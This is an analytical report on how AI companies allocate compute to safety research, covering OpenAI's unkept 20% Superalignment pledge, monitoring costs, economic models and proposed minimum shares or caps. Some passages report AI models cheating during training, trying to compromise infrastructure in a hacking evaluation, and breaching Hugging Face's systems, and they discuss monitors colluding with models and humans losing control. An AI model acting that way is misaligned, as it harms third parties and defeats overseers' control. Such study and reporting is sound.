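Many people heard a simpler version of the promise. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, told listeners that a fifth of OpenAI's computational resources would go to the project. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases.

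One sceptical listener asked Wiblin whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Wiblin added that some people had noticed that the promise covered only the 2023 stock, a fifth of which might look small once OpenAI had bought more chips. Leike answered that people should compare the promise with earlier spending on alignment, not spending on capabilities. By that standard, it was an increase of much more than threefold.

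Wiblin suggested that such a small team would have an extraordinary amount of compute per person. Leike disagreed, saying the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, for example, and another team with more experience of large training runs might then use most of the compute to scale it up. Leike said this long before any public dispute, which is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the role of other teams afterwards.

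### What the team received

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. A few days later the business magazine Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about six unnamed sources who knew the team's work.

According to these sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team's budget was always far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond their budget. OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests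 for comment.

One source said nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five sources said that the team found it harder to get compute after this. Sutskever no longer directed its work, and he had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If this account is right, the team may have lost compute partly because of a power struggle. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise.

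When he resigned, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This supports the unnamed sources' account of a shortage, though Leike gave no figures and "sometimes" is milder than what they described. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the team had to hold back its more ambitious ideas for lack of compute.

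The only public figure for the team's share comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The quoted passage includes no figure from OpenAI for the team's share.

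The New Yorker's four sources may overlap with Fortune's six, so the two articles may not be independent. Team members had reasons to be angry with OpenAI and may not have known exactly how much compute the company had. However, Fortune's sources took some risk by talking, since they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. On balance the accounts seem credible, because they agree on the main point and fit what Leike said under his own name. But the 1 to 2% figure is an insiders' estimate, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published records that would confirm or correct it.

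Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. 1 to 2% of that would be roughly $70 million to $140 million, or 1.4 to 2.7% of spending on R&D compute. That is a lot of money for about 25 people, but a small part of what they expected.

Because its hardware was old, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power could have been even smaller than its share of chips. If the team had 2% of the company's chips, and each did a third as much work as the other chips, it had about 0.7% of the computing power. But the promise covered compute secured by July 2023, so giving the team older chips didn't necessarily break it.

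### How OpenAI restated the promise

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) sent Altman a list of questions about safety. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (NDTV, 2024), which meant he didn't have to give the actual percentage. He said OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. Altman wrote on X on August 1 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july".

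Critics objected that this was a different promise. They were right that the purpose had changed, though OpenAI had a better case on which teams could use the compute. The 2023 post mentioned many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin the same thing. But those teams were supposed to work on aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI had explicitly separated in 2023 from its work on the safety of current products. Under Altman's wording, both kinds of work could count toward the 20%.

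The change could matter a lot because OpenAI already did a lot of work on aligning current products. In 2023 Leike told Filan that the practical work of aligning ChatGPT probably involved more than a hundred people, while his own team had about 20. Suppose that product safety already used 15 units of compute and research on superintelligence used 2. A company that owed 20 units would have to find 18 more under the 2023 promise, but only 3 more under the 2024 version. It could cover those 3 by monitoring customers more, which has little to do with the research that the Superalignment team wanted to do. The monitoring overhead of about 20% that Constantin reported in August 2026 is a separate figure and doesn't show that OpenAI kept either version of the promise.

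In another respect, Altman's wording made the promise larger, because he wrote of "the computing resources" without limiting them to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Taken literally, that means a fifth of all the company's compute. The senators' question had also left out the limit, but Kwon's letter kept it. A year after the announcement, people on both sides were still using "20%" for very different amounts of compute.

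### How much 20% could be

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. If OpenAI uses 100 units in the first year and its annual compute then triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units, it uses 4,000 units over four years.

The table shows each schedule as a share of that year's compute.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
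|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

In the first schedule, the 20% is a budget that OpenAI uses up over four years. In the second, it is a fifth of the chips, which researchers keep for the whole period, giving them four times as much compute. Both are reasonable ways to read "20% of the compute we've secured". The last schedule, which many people had in mind in 2023, requires 40 times as much compute as the first.

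Because OpenAI's compute grows so quickly, even 20 units a year is less than 1% of it in the fourth year. A company could therefore keep this version of the promise in full while safety research became a tiny part of its work.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. According to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Allowing for this, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, 5 units would be about 0.08% of compute in the fourth year, instead of 0.2%.

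A rough estimate from OpenAI's figures puts the promised compute at 0.04 gigawatts, which is a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it had in 2023 and about 2% of what it had in 2025. Counting the orders OpenAI had already placed in July 2023 would raise the estimate. If those orders covered all of its growth in 2024, the promised fifth would be 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 2025 total.

Because the promise included chips on order, OpenAI had a good reason not to hand over the full 20% at once. If half of the 100 units were still on order, the company was running only 50 in July 2023, and giving the project 20 immediately would have taken 40% of them.

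The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% of the company's compute equals 1 to 2 units in the first year. This is far below 20 units and less than half of 5, but it matches the schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end. The figure is also undated. If the four people were describing early 2024, and OpenAI's compute had doubled by then, the team was receiving 2 to 4 units a year, which is not much below 5.

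### What the promise left unstated

People need to know six things about a compute commitment to check whether a company has kept it. OpenAI's 2023 post partly covered four of them.

| Term | What OpenAI said in 2023 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20% of the compute secured to date | The amount in chips, GPU-hours or dollars |
| Period | The next four years | How much was due each year |
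| Recipient | A new team, with contributions from many others | How much each team would control |
| What counts | Work on aligning superintelligence | Whether work that also improves current products counts |
| Who reports | Nothing | Who would add up the compute, and whether they would publish it |
| What happens on failure | Nothing about compute | Whether OpenAI would make up a shortfall |

OpenAI did accept some responsibility for the research goal. When Filan asked what would happen if the four years ran out without a solution, Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public. He didn't say what would happen if the project never received its compute.

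Another gap is how to count compute that a company offers but nobody uses. In 2023 Leike said that his team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use its share wisely. If OpenAI had offered 20 units and the team had used only 8, OpenAI could reasonably have said that it had done its part. If OpenAI had counted only what the team used, it could have refused every extra request and blamed the low total on weak demand. A good commitment would therefore require the company to publish how much compute it offered, how much researchers used, and how many requests it refused.

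A hypothetical company with 50,000 identical chips could promise a fifth of its compute in a way that people can check. A fifth is 10,000 chips, which provide about 22 million GPU-hours a quarter. The company could promise to offer that many GPU-hours every quarter for four years to research on aligning systems smarter than humans. It would name the type of chip, so that it couldn't meet the target with its slowest machines. It would also publish the total within two months of each quarter's end and make up any shortfall in the next quarter.

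This would reveal the size of the company's stock of compute, because anyone could multiply 22 million by five. To keep this secret, a company could give the exact target to an auditor and publish only the percentage it had met, such as 85%. People would have to trust the auditor, but they could see whether the company was falling behind, which OpenAI's researchers apparently couldn't.

### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

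If the people who spoke to Fortune and The New Yorker are right, OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team anything close to a fifth of its compute. Researchers who joined or stayed because they expected it have good reason to feel misled. OpenAI had already benefited from the promise, which Leike told The New Yorker had been "a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi considers the 20% pledge a valuable promise that OpenAI broke on a massive scale.

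It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the promise as written. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI never promised the team a minimum for the first year. The company can also count other teams' superintelligence research toward the 20%, and outsiders don't know how much of that research it has done since 2024.

OpenAI could still meet the smallest version of the promise with a very small share of its compute. If it had provided only 2 of the 20 units by the start of the fourth year, the missing 18 would be about 0.7% of that year's compute. Anthropic's narrow measure of safety work came to 6% of its R&D compute during one week in 2026. That measure covers more than research on superintelligence, but if OpenAI devotes a roughly similar share, it may reach 20 units without making a special effort to keep the promise.

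There was also a technical case for providing most of the compute late. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to run at large scale. He expected to need the most compute once OpenAI had built an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and he told Filan that this part of the work should be mostly finished after about three years. A small budget in 2023 could have been a sensible start to such a plan.

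However, the reported events don't fit that plan very well. The team kept asking for more compute, so it evidently had experiments it wanted to run at the time. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. An executive who expected to provide the compute later would more naturally have told him to wait. If the report is accurate, it is the strongest public evidence that OpenAI's leadership didn't intend to deliver the 20% on any schedule. Altman's statement in August 2024 contradicts it, but he gave no figures.

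OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has used each year since then for research on aligning superintelligence. Publishing the first number would probably reveal very little to competitors, because it is more than three years old and OpenAI says its compute had grown almost tenfold by 2025.

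## How safety work competes for compute inside a company

Every chip-hour that a company gives to safety research is one it can't use to serve a customer, test a capability idea or extend a training run. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, makes much of this choice. He described the process in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and a colleague rank about 300 research projects in a spreadsheet. Their compute allocations then show the research staff of about 500 what the company prioritizes. Chen said the hardest part is telling people that OpenAI can't support their project for now. Some researchers try to make backroom deals for chips.

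Safety research is at a disadvantage in this kind of ranking because its benefits are hard to measure and often slow to arrive. A customer's payment arrives within weeks, and the company knows what it earned per chip-hour. Testing a capability idea produces a benchmark score, often within days. A longer training run takes months, but engineers can use trends from smaller runs to estimate roughly how much better the model will be. The benefit of safety research is often that it prevents accidents, and the company can't directly observe how many it has prevented.

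The value of safety work is hard to compare with revenue, as an invented example shows. A company earns $4 from each chip-hour it sells to customers. A safety project would take 100,000 chip-hours and lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 million, or $10 per chip-hour, so the project should come before customers. But if the project lowers the chance by only a tenth as much, it is worth $1 per chip-hour, and customers should come first. No practical test can tell such small changes in a rare risk apart, so whoever ranks the projects has to compare a known $4 with a value that might be $1 or $10.

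Companies sometimes take compute from all research to serve customers. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company moved a lot of compute from research to serving users. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI is going into the new year with some real loser energy*. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he predicted that the world would not have enough compute to satisfy all the demand.

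A company may also keep compute for research when it could sell that compute to customers. In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy in order to keep compute for research, and so values that compute more than the revenue it could earn. Safety research therefore has to compete with capability research that the company may already put ahead of paying customers. Demand for capability experiments will probably grow as AI makes ideas easier to prepare.

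The case for giving safety research a larger share of compute depends on three premises: more compute would improve the research, companies won't provide enough unprompted, and the benefit outweighs whatever the company gives up.

### Whether safety research is short of compute

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that safety research needs ways to turn compute into progress. He thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the growing stakes. Further improvement will take many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and large groups of agents. AI can help with these experiments, but Barak doesn't expect it to be a "magic bullet". Companies can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because they keep giving it more important work in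 the meantime.

This is a reason to add compute only where researchers already have a method that improves with scale. Barak's best example is using models to monitor other models. People can no longer review everything AI agents do, but a company can run more monitors. This works as long as the monitors don't collude with the models they check, and Barak sees no significant sign of collusion so far.

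Monitoring can need a lot of compute. In August 2026 OpenAI described a system in which simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. The system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, so the increase for a whole training run is smaller. For example, if a reinforcement learning run uses 70% of its compute to generate attempts, monitoring them adds about 14% to the total.

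Some alignment training also needs large-scale compute because it has to take place on the most capable models. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning on these models, and is building training tasks that reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Small models may not be good substitutes in this work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that complex cheating became more common over the course of one training run of an advanced internal model. Researchers who tested only a small model or an early checkpoint might have missed the problem.

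Other useful safety work needs little compute. OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking evaluation, and found that running it with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate of attempts more than 100-fold. Adding these instructions and software doesn't require training a new model, and neither does much interpretability research.

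Safety teams may be short of people rather than compute. People who run AI safety organisations often say they lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones, although that is weaker evidence about companies, which can pay far more. A shortage of people makes extra compute less useful. The formula that Tadepalli uses for capability research has an exponent of 0.45 on compute. If safety research followed the same formula, four times the compute with the same staff would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.2, progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the exponent for safety research.

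AI agents could turn a shortage of people into a shortage of compute, since a company could run more agents instead of hiring. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is capable enough to do it. However, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to automating alignment research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If so, a company that saves its safety compute for that period may be unable to use it well.

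The most direct evidence of a compute shortage is a backlog of good safety experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have had one, since Fortune (2024) reported that leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity. This evidence covers only one team and is more than two years old. Today the case for more compute is strongest for monitoring and for alignment training on the largest models, and weaker for research that depends mainly on new ideas.

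### Whether companies would provide enough anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, since customers want reliable models and a serious accident can delay a company's own research. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* says that growth pays for continued investment in safety, research and infrastructure. Growth can plausibly increase the amount of compute that safety gets, but safety's share of the total could still fall. If a company triples its compute and doubles its safety compute, the safety share falls by a third.

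The commercial incentive to do safety work is also too small when other people would suffer much of the harm. Suppose the company in the earlier example would bear only a fifth of the cost of a $10 billion accident. The safety project would then be worth $10 per chip-hour to society but only $2 to the company, which could earn $4 by using the chips to serve customers instead. A company that cares only about profit would turn the project down even if it could measure the risk perfectly.

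Commercial pressure can also leave gaps in safeguards inside a company. OpenAI did not apply its full product safeguards to the internal evaluations in the July 2026 incident, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had invested in monitors for other internal work but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the cost of compute was one reason it didn't run the monitors, but customers never saw these tests and so had no direct reason to ask for safeguards on them.

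A separate safety team with its own compute budget may not be the best way to fill such gaps. After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, several safety experts told The Information that separating it from the rest of research might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can put their methods into the main run instead of asking for a second one. This matters more now that OpenAI applies alignment techniques throughout reinforcement learning.

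But safety work is easier to cut when it has no compute budget of its own. If an engineer has one week of chip time for both honesty training and improving a coding score, a launch deadline can lead the engineer to skip the honesty training without anyone formally refusing it. The company could still spread safety researchers across its teams and reserve some chip-hours for their projects. The argument for combining teams only supports changing where researchers sit, and how much compute they control is a separate decision.

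### OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows that a company can change its priorities within weeks. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could involve executing code or reaching the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Later measures included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on upcoming products and the hold on the largest planned run.

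Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs involving cyber capabilities or Astra were still on hold in mid-August. Both reports rely on OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI changed who got resources in three main ways:

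- **Access to secure systems.** Many jobs had to move to more isolated computing environments before they could restart. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, so for a time they had priority over capability research.
- **Staff.** The company redirected employees to security, safety and alignment. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that a quarter of its production engineers had moved to securing OpenAI itself.
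- **Compute for monitoring.** OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools.

OpenAI said the changes came at great cost and delayed its research, but it didn't publish how many chip-hours moved. Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but gave no number or definition. The two-week pause may have been a small part of the total, and the hold on the largest run probably mattered more. If the runs paused for two weeks normally took 10% of R&D compute, the pause would affect about 0.4% of a year's R&D compute, and OpenAI could have used the chips for something else.

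The incident made the benefits of safety work much easier to see. Before July, an extra monitor on an internal test protected against an accident that might never happen. Afterwards, OpenAI knew what such an accident looked like and could check which safeguards would have caught it. This helps explain why the company could justify a 20% overhead in August that it had not required before.

Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI hadn't used its models to secure its own systems earlier. He replied that OpenAI had started building a more secure test environment early in the year, and that the less capable models available a few months earlier would have made much less progress. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument to postpone almost any safety work, since next year's models will always be better at it. Barak's warning about waiting for AI to solve alignment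 applies here too.

It isn't clear how long the new priorities will last, because a company can reverse an internal reallocation as quickly as it made it, and outsiders would have few ways to notice. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* on a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had helped investigate the incident. Three former employees published a letter about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute doesn't show that safety work lost compute.

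### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A company that gives safety research more compute has to take it from something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the model, a regulator divides one company's compute to minimise the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI.

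The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, while the company's total compute doubles every six months.

Capability advances in proportion to the square root of the compute it receives. Halving capability research's share therefore makes progress about 29% slower at any given date and capability level, and delays the end of the period by about four months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

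monthly hazard = (risk from the current capability level + risk from new capability gains) × e^(−S)

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by about 21%.

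The regulator also cannot deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time but also keeps the company longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's baseline, the extra time matters more, so moving a small amount of compute from capability research to safety cuts total hazard by 25% more than moving the same amount from customers.

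However, slowing capability research also costs customers something, because better models arrive later. It delays the moment when capability research ends and its chips become available, too. The size of this cost depends on how many of those chips customers can use:

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff period | Cost to customers of taking compute from capability research, compared with taking it from them directly | Cheaper source of safety compute |
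|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 68% higher | Customers |
| 63.5% | 25% higher | Equal |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 6% lower | Capability research |

Below a threshold of 63.5%, the company should also move some compute away from capability research, but above it the extra safety from slowing that research isn't worth the extra loss to customers.

This threshold depends heavily on the starting shares and on how services are valued in the model. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, extra safety compute should come from it, no matter how many chips customers can use. Gan applies this result to Anthropic, whose filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. By that figure, Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73%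 includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64%. Extra safety compute should also come from capability research if the regulator is willing to let customers lose more than about 30% of their services, because each further cut hurts customers more.

Gan's main results start from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| Division of compute | Safety's share | Probability of catastrophe |
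|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase, taken from customers | 14.8% | 58% |
| Early increase, taken from customers | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |
| Early increase, also taken from capability research, when customers can't use freed chips | Highest early on | 50% |

If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the early increase taken from customers lowers it to 14%. The policy cuts H by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 or from 0.29 to 0.15, so the difference between 51% and 14% comes from the starting probability. These percentages are model outputs based on assumptions Gan chose, including that starting probability, and are not estimates of the real risk.

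The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example also includes a probability of 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to that level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's companion paper, treats the link between the 40% and a 12-month pause as a modelling assumption. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well and that more compute improves it, so the model can't show whether safety research is actually short of compute.

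Another important assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test, Gan let the danger continue afterwards, and the probability of catastrophe was about 99% even with a constant increase in safety compute. The model covers only one company and represents its rivals by the 12-month deadline, so it leaves out how they might respond if the company slowed down.

In Gan's baseline, safety research is more valuable early, because the knowledge it produces lowers the hazard for the rest of the period. Early research also takes less away from customers, since the company's compute and models are still growing. Saving safety compute for later, as Leike's plan for Superalignment suggested, would be better only if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. If its productivity rose steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the takeoff period.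 Someone who expects AI to automate alignment research might find that plausible, but if institutional barriers hold automation back, a company that waits would miss the months when safety compute does the most good.

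## Proposed minimum shares for safety and limits on capability research

A government, or a group of companies acting together, could use a floor or a cap to change how AI companies divide their compute. A floor sets a minimum share for safety work, with the aim of increasing safety research while leaving companies free to expand everything else. A cap sets a maximum share for capability research, to delay more capable models and give safety researchers and governments more time to prepare for them.

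### The difference in numbers

Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute and gives 6% of it to safety, the share Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026. That leaves 94 units for other work. If the company's R&D compute then quadruples to 400 units and safety's share rises to 25%, safety gets 100 units, almost 17 times as much as before, but other work still grows to 300 units. To hold other work at 94 units, safety's minimum share would have to be 76.5%.

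A cap usually applies to a company's total compute, including what it uses to serve customers. If the original 100 units were two thirds of the company's compute, the company had 150 units in total and has 600 after growing fourfold. A 15% cap then allows 90 units of capability research, slightly less than the company started with. The table treats all R&D other than safety as capability research.

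| Rule after compute quadruples | Safety R&D | Other R&D |
|---|---|---|
| None, and safety stays at 6% of R&D | 24 | 376 |
| Floor of 25% of R&D | 100 | 300 |
| Floor of one third of R&D | 133 | 267 |
| Cap of 15% of all compute | The company decides | At most 90 |

By the formula Tadepalli uses for research progress, with the same amount of labour, the 25% floor makes progress about 10% slower than with no rule, and the cap makes it about 47% slower. The cap still allows compute for capability research to grow, up to 360 units if the company's compute quadruples again.

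Minimum shares for other uses of compute can also cap capability research if they are high enough. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government could make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

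The best-known call for a minimum share is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by 25 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper urged big technology firms and government funders to devote "at least one-third" of their AI R&D spending to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list of problems is broad and includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against misuse.

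The proposed one-third minimum applies to spending, so it doesn't require a third of compute. For example, a company that spends 70% of its R&D budget on compute and 30% on staff could reach one third by giving safety 60% of the staff spending and 22% of the compute.

Bengio and colleagues argued that safety research was far behind, at an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications, and that training bigger models would not solve its problems. That supports a large increase, but not one third in particular. Their only stated reason for the number was that it would be comparable to funding for capabilities. They also acknowledged that nobody knew whether technical work could solve these problems in time.

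A more recent proposal ties safety's share of compute to model capabilities. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies give safety 25% of compute once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The share would rise as models improved further.

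The 25% comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost, and 25% is the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear accident with the worst AI attack so far. ptd puts the damage from the accident, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the damage from the attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The best public model at the time scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point rise used to go with a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete.

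At $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for the hack, damage has to double about 7.3 times to reach $700 billion:

169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 205

The calculation is very sensitive to the doubling assumption, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. The threshold would be about 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and about 242 if it doubled every 10. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at almost everything at 210, so a threshold of 242 would come much too late. A single hack is also a doubtful baseline, since the damage depended on how much money Binance held as well as on what AI could do.

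The nuclear comparison shows that a dangerous industry can survive while spending a quarter of its construction costs on safety, but it is much weaker support for choosing 25% for AI. Nuclear regulators require specific protections, such as backup cooling, and the safety share depends on what those cost. If turbines get cheaper, safety's share of the cost rises, but the plant is no safer. Most of the safety money also pays for proven equipment, which is more like monitoring a model than doing research on unsolved problems. And builders install the protections before the reactor starts, whereas ptd's floor would take effect only when models were already very capable.

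ptd admits that 25% is not enough, and defends it as something companies might accept that would also set a precedent for stricter rules. That is probably the best argument for the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the nuclear figures.

### The AI Futures Project's cap

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal for the AI Futures Project limits capability research directly, using their broad definition of it. They show the cap's effect on the invented company in their example disclosure:

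| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer conversations used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute freed from capability research goes to serving customers, so the company can keep earning money from it. R&D with little effect on capabilities also rises from about 6% of all R&D to more than a third. If all of it were safety research, the company would exceed a one-third minimum for safety's share of R&D compute, largely because its capability research had shrunk. But a cap on capability research alone doesn't require the company to reach that share, since it could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

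Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company in their example would have to cut capability research a little further to meet that cap. Dean and Larsen call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

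The delay depends on how strongly progress responds to compute, how fast compute grows and how well companies obey the cap. The AI Futures Project's August modelling assumed that the limits would start when AI could fully automate coding. It used the median forecasts of two members of the group and assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute for capability research. The November estimate may use different assumptions.

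A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting capability research from 66% to 15% of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, capability research returns to its previous level after about 13 months. If progress also rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the same cut at the start of an 18-month takeoff period would delay its end by about nine months. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible if these assumptions hold.

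Slower growth in compute would have a more lasting effect than a single cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a case in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. A cap at a fixed percentage reduces the compute for capability research once, and after that this compute grows as fast as the company's total. To keep progress slow, regulators would have to lower the percentage repeatedly.

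The AI Futures Project notes that a fixed percentage also gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety research. One alternative is to let companies automate research only with models that are at least nine months old, which would slow progress more at higher capability levels. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limits on R&D compute that change over time, plus a tax on deploying models above a certain capability level.

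A cap also has to cover experiments. If regulators delay only large training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods and use them all at once when the next run goes ahead. Lifland calls this build-up a software overhang and warns that other countries could steal the unused methods.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic saw no need to, according to Constantin. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months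 a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

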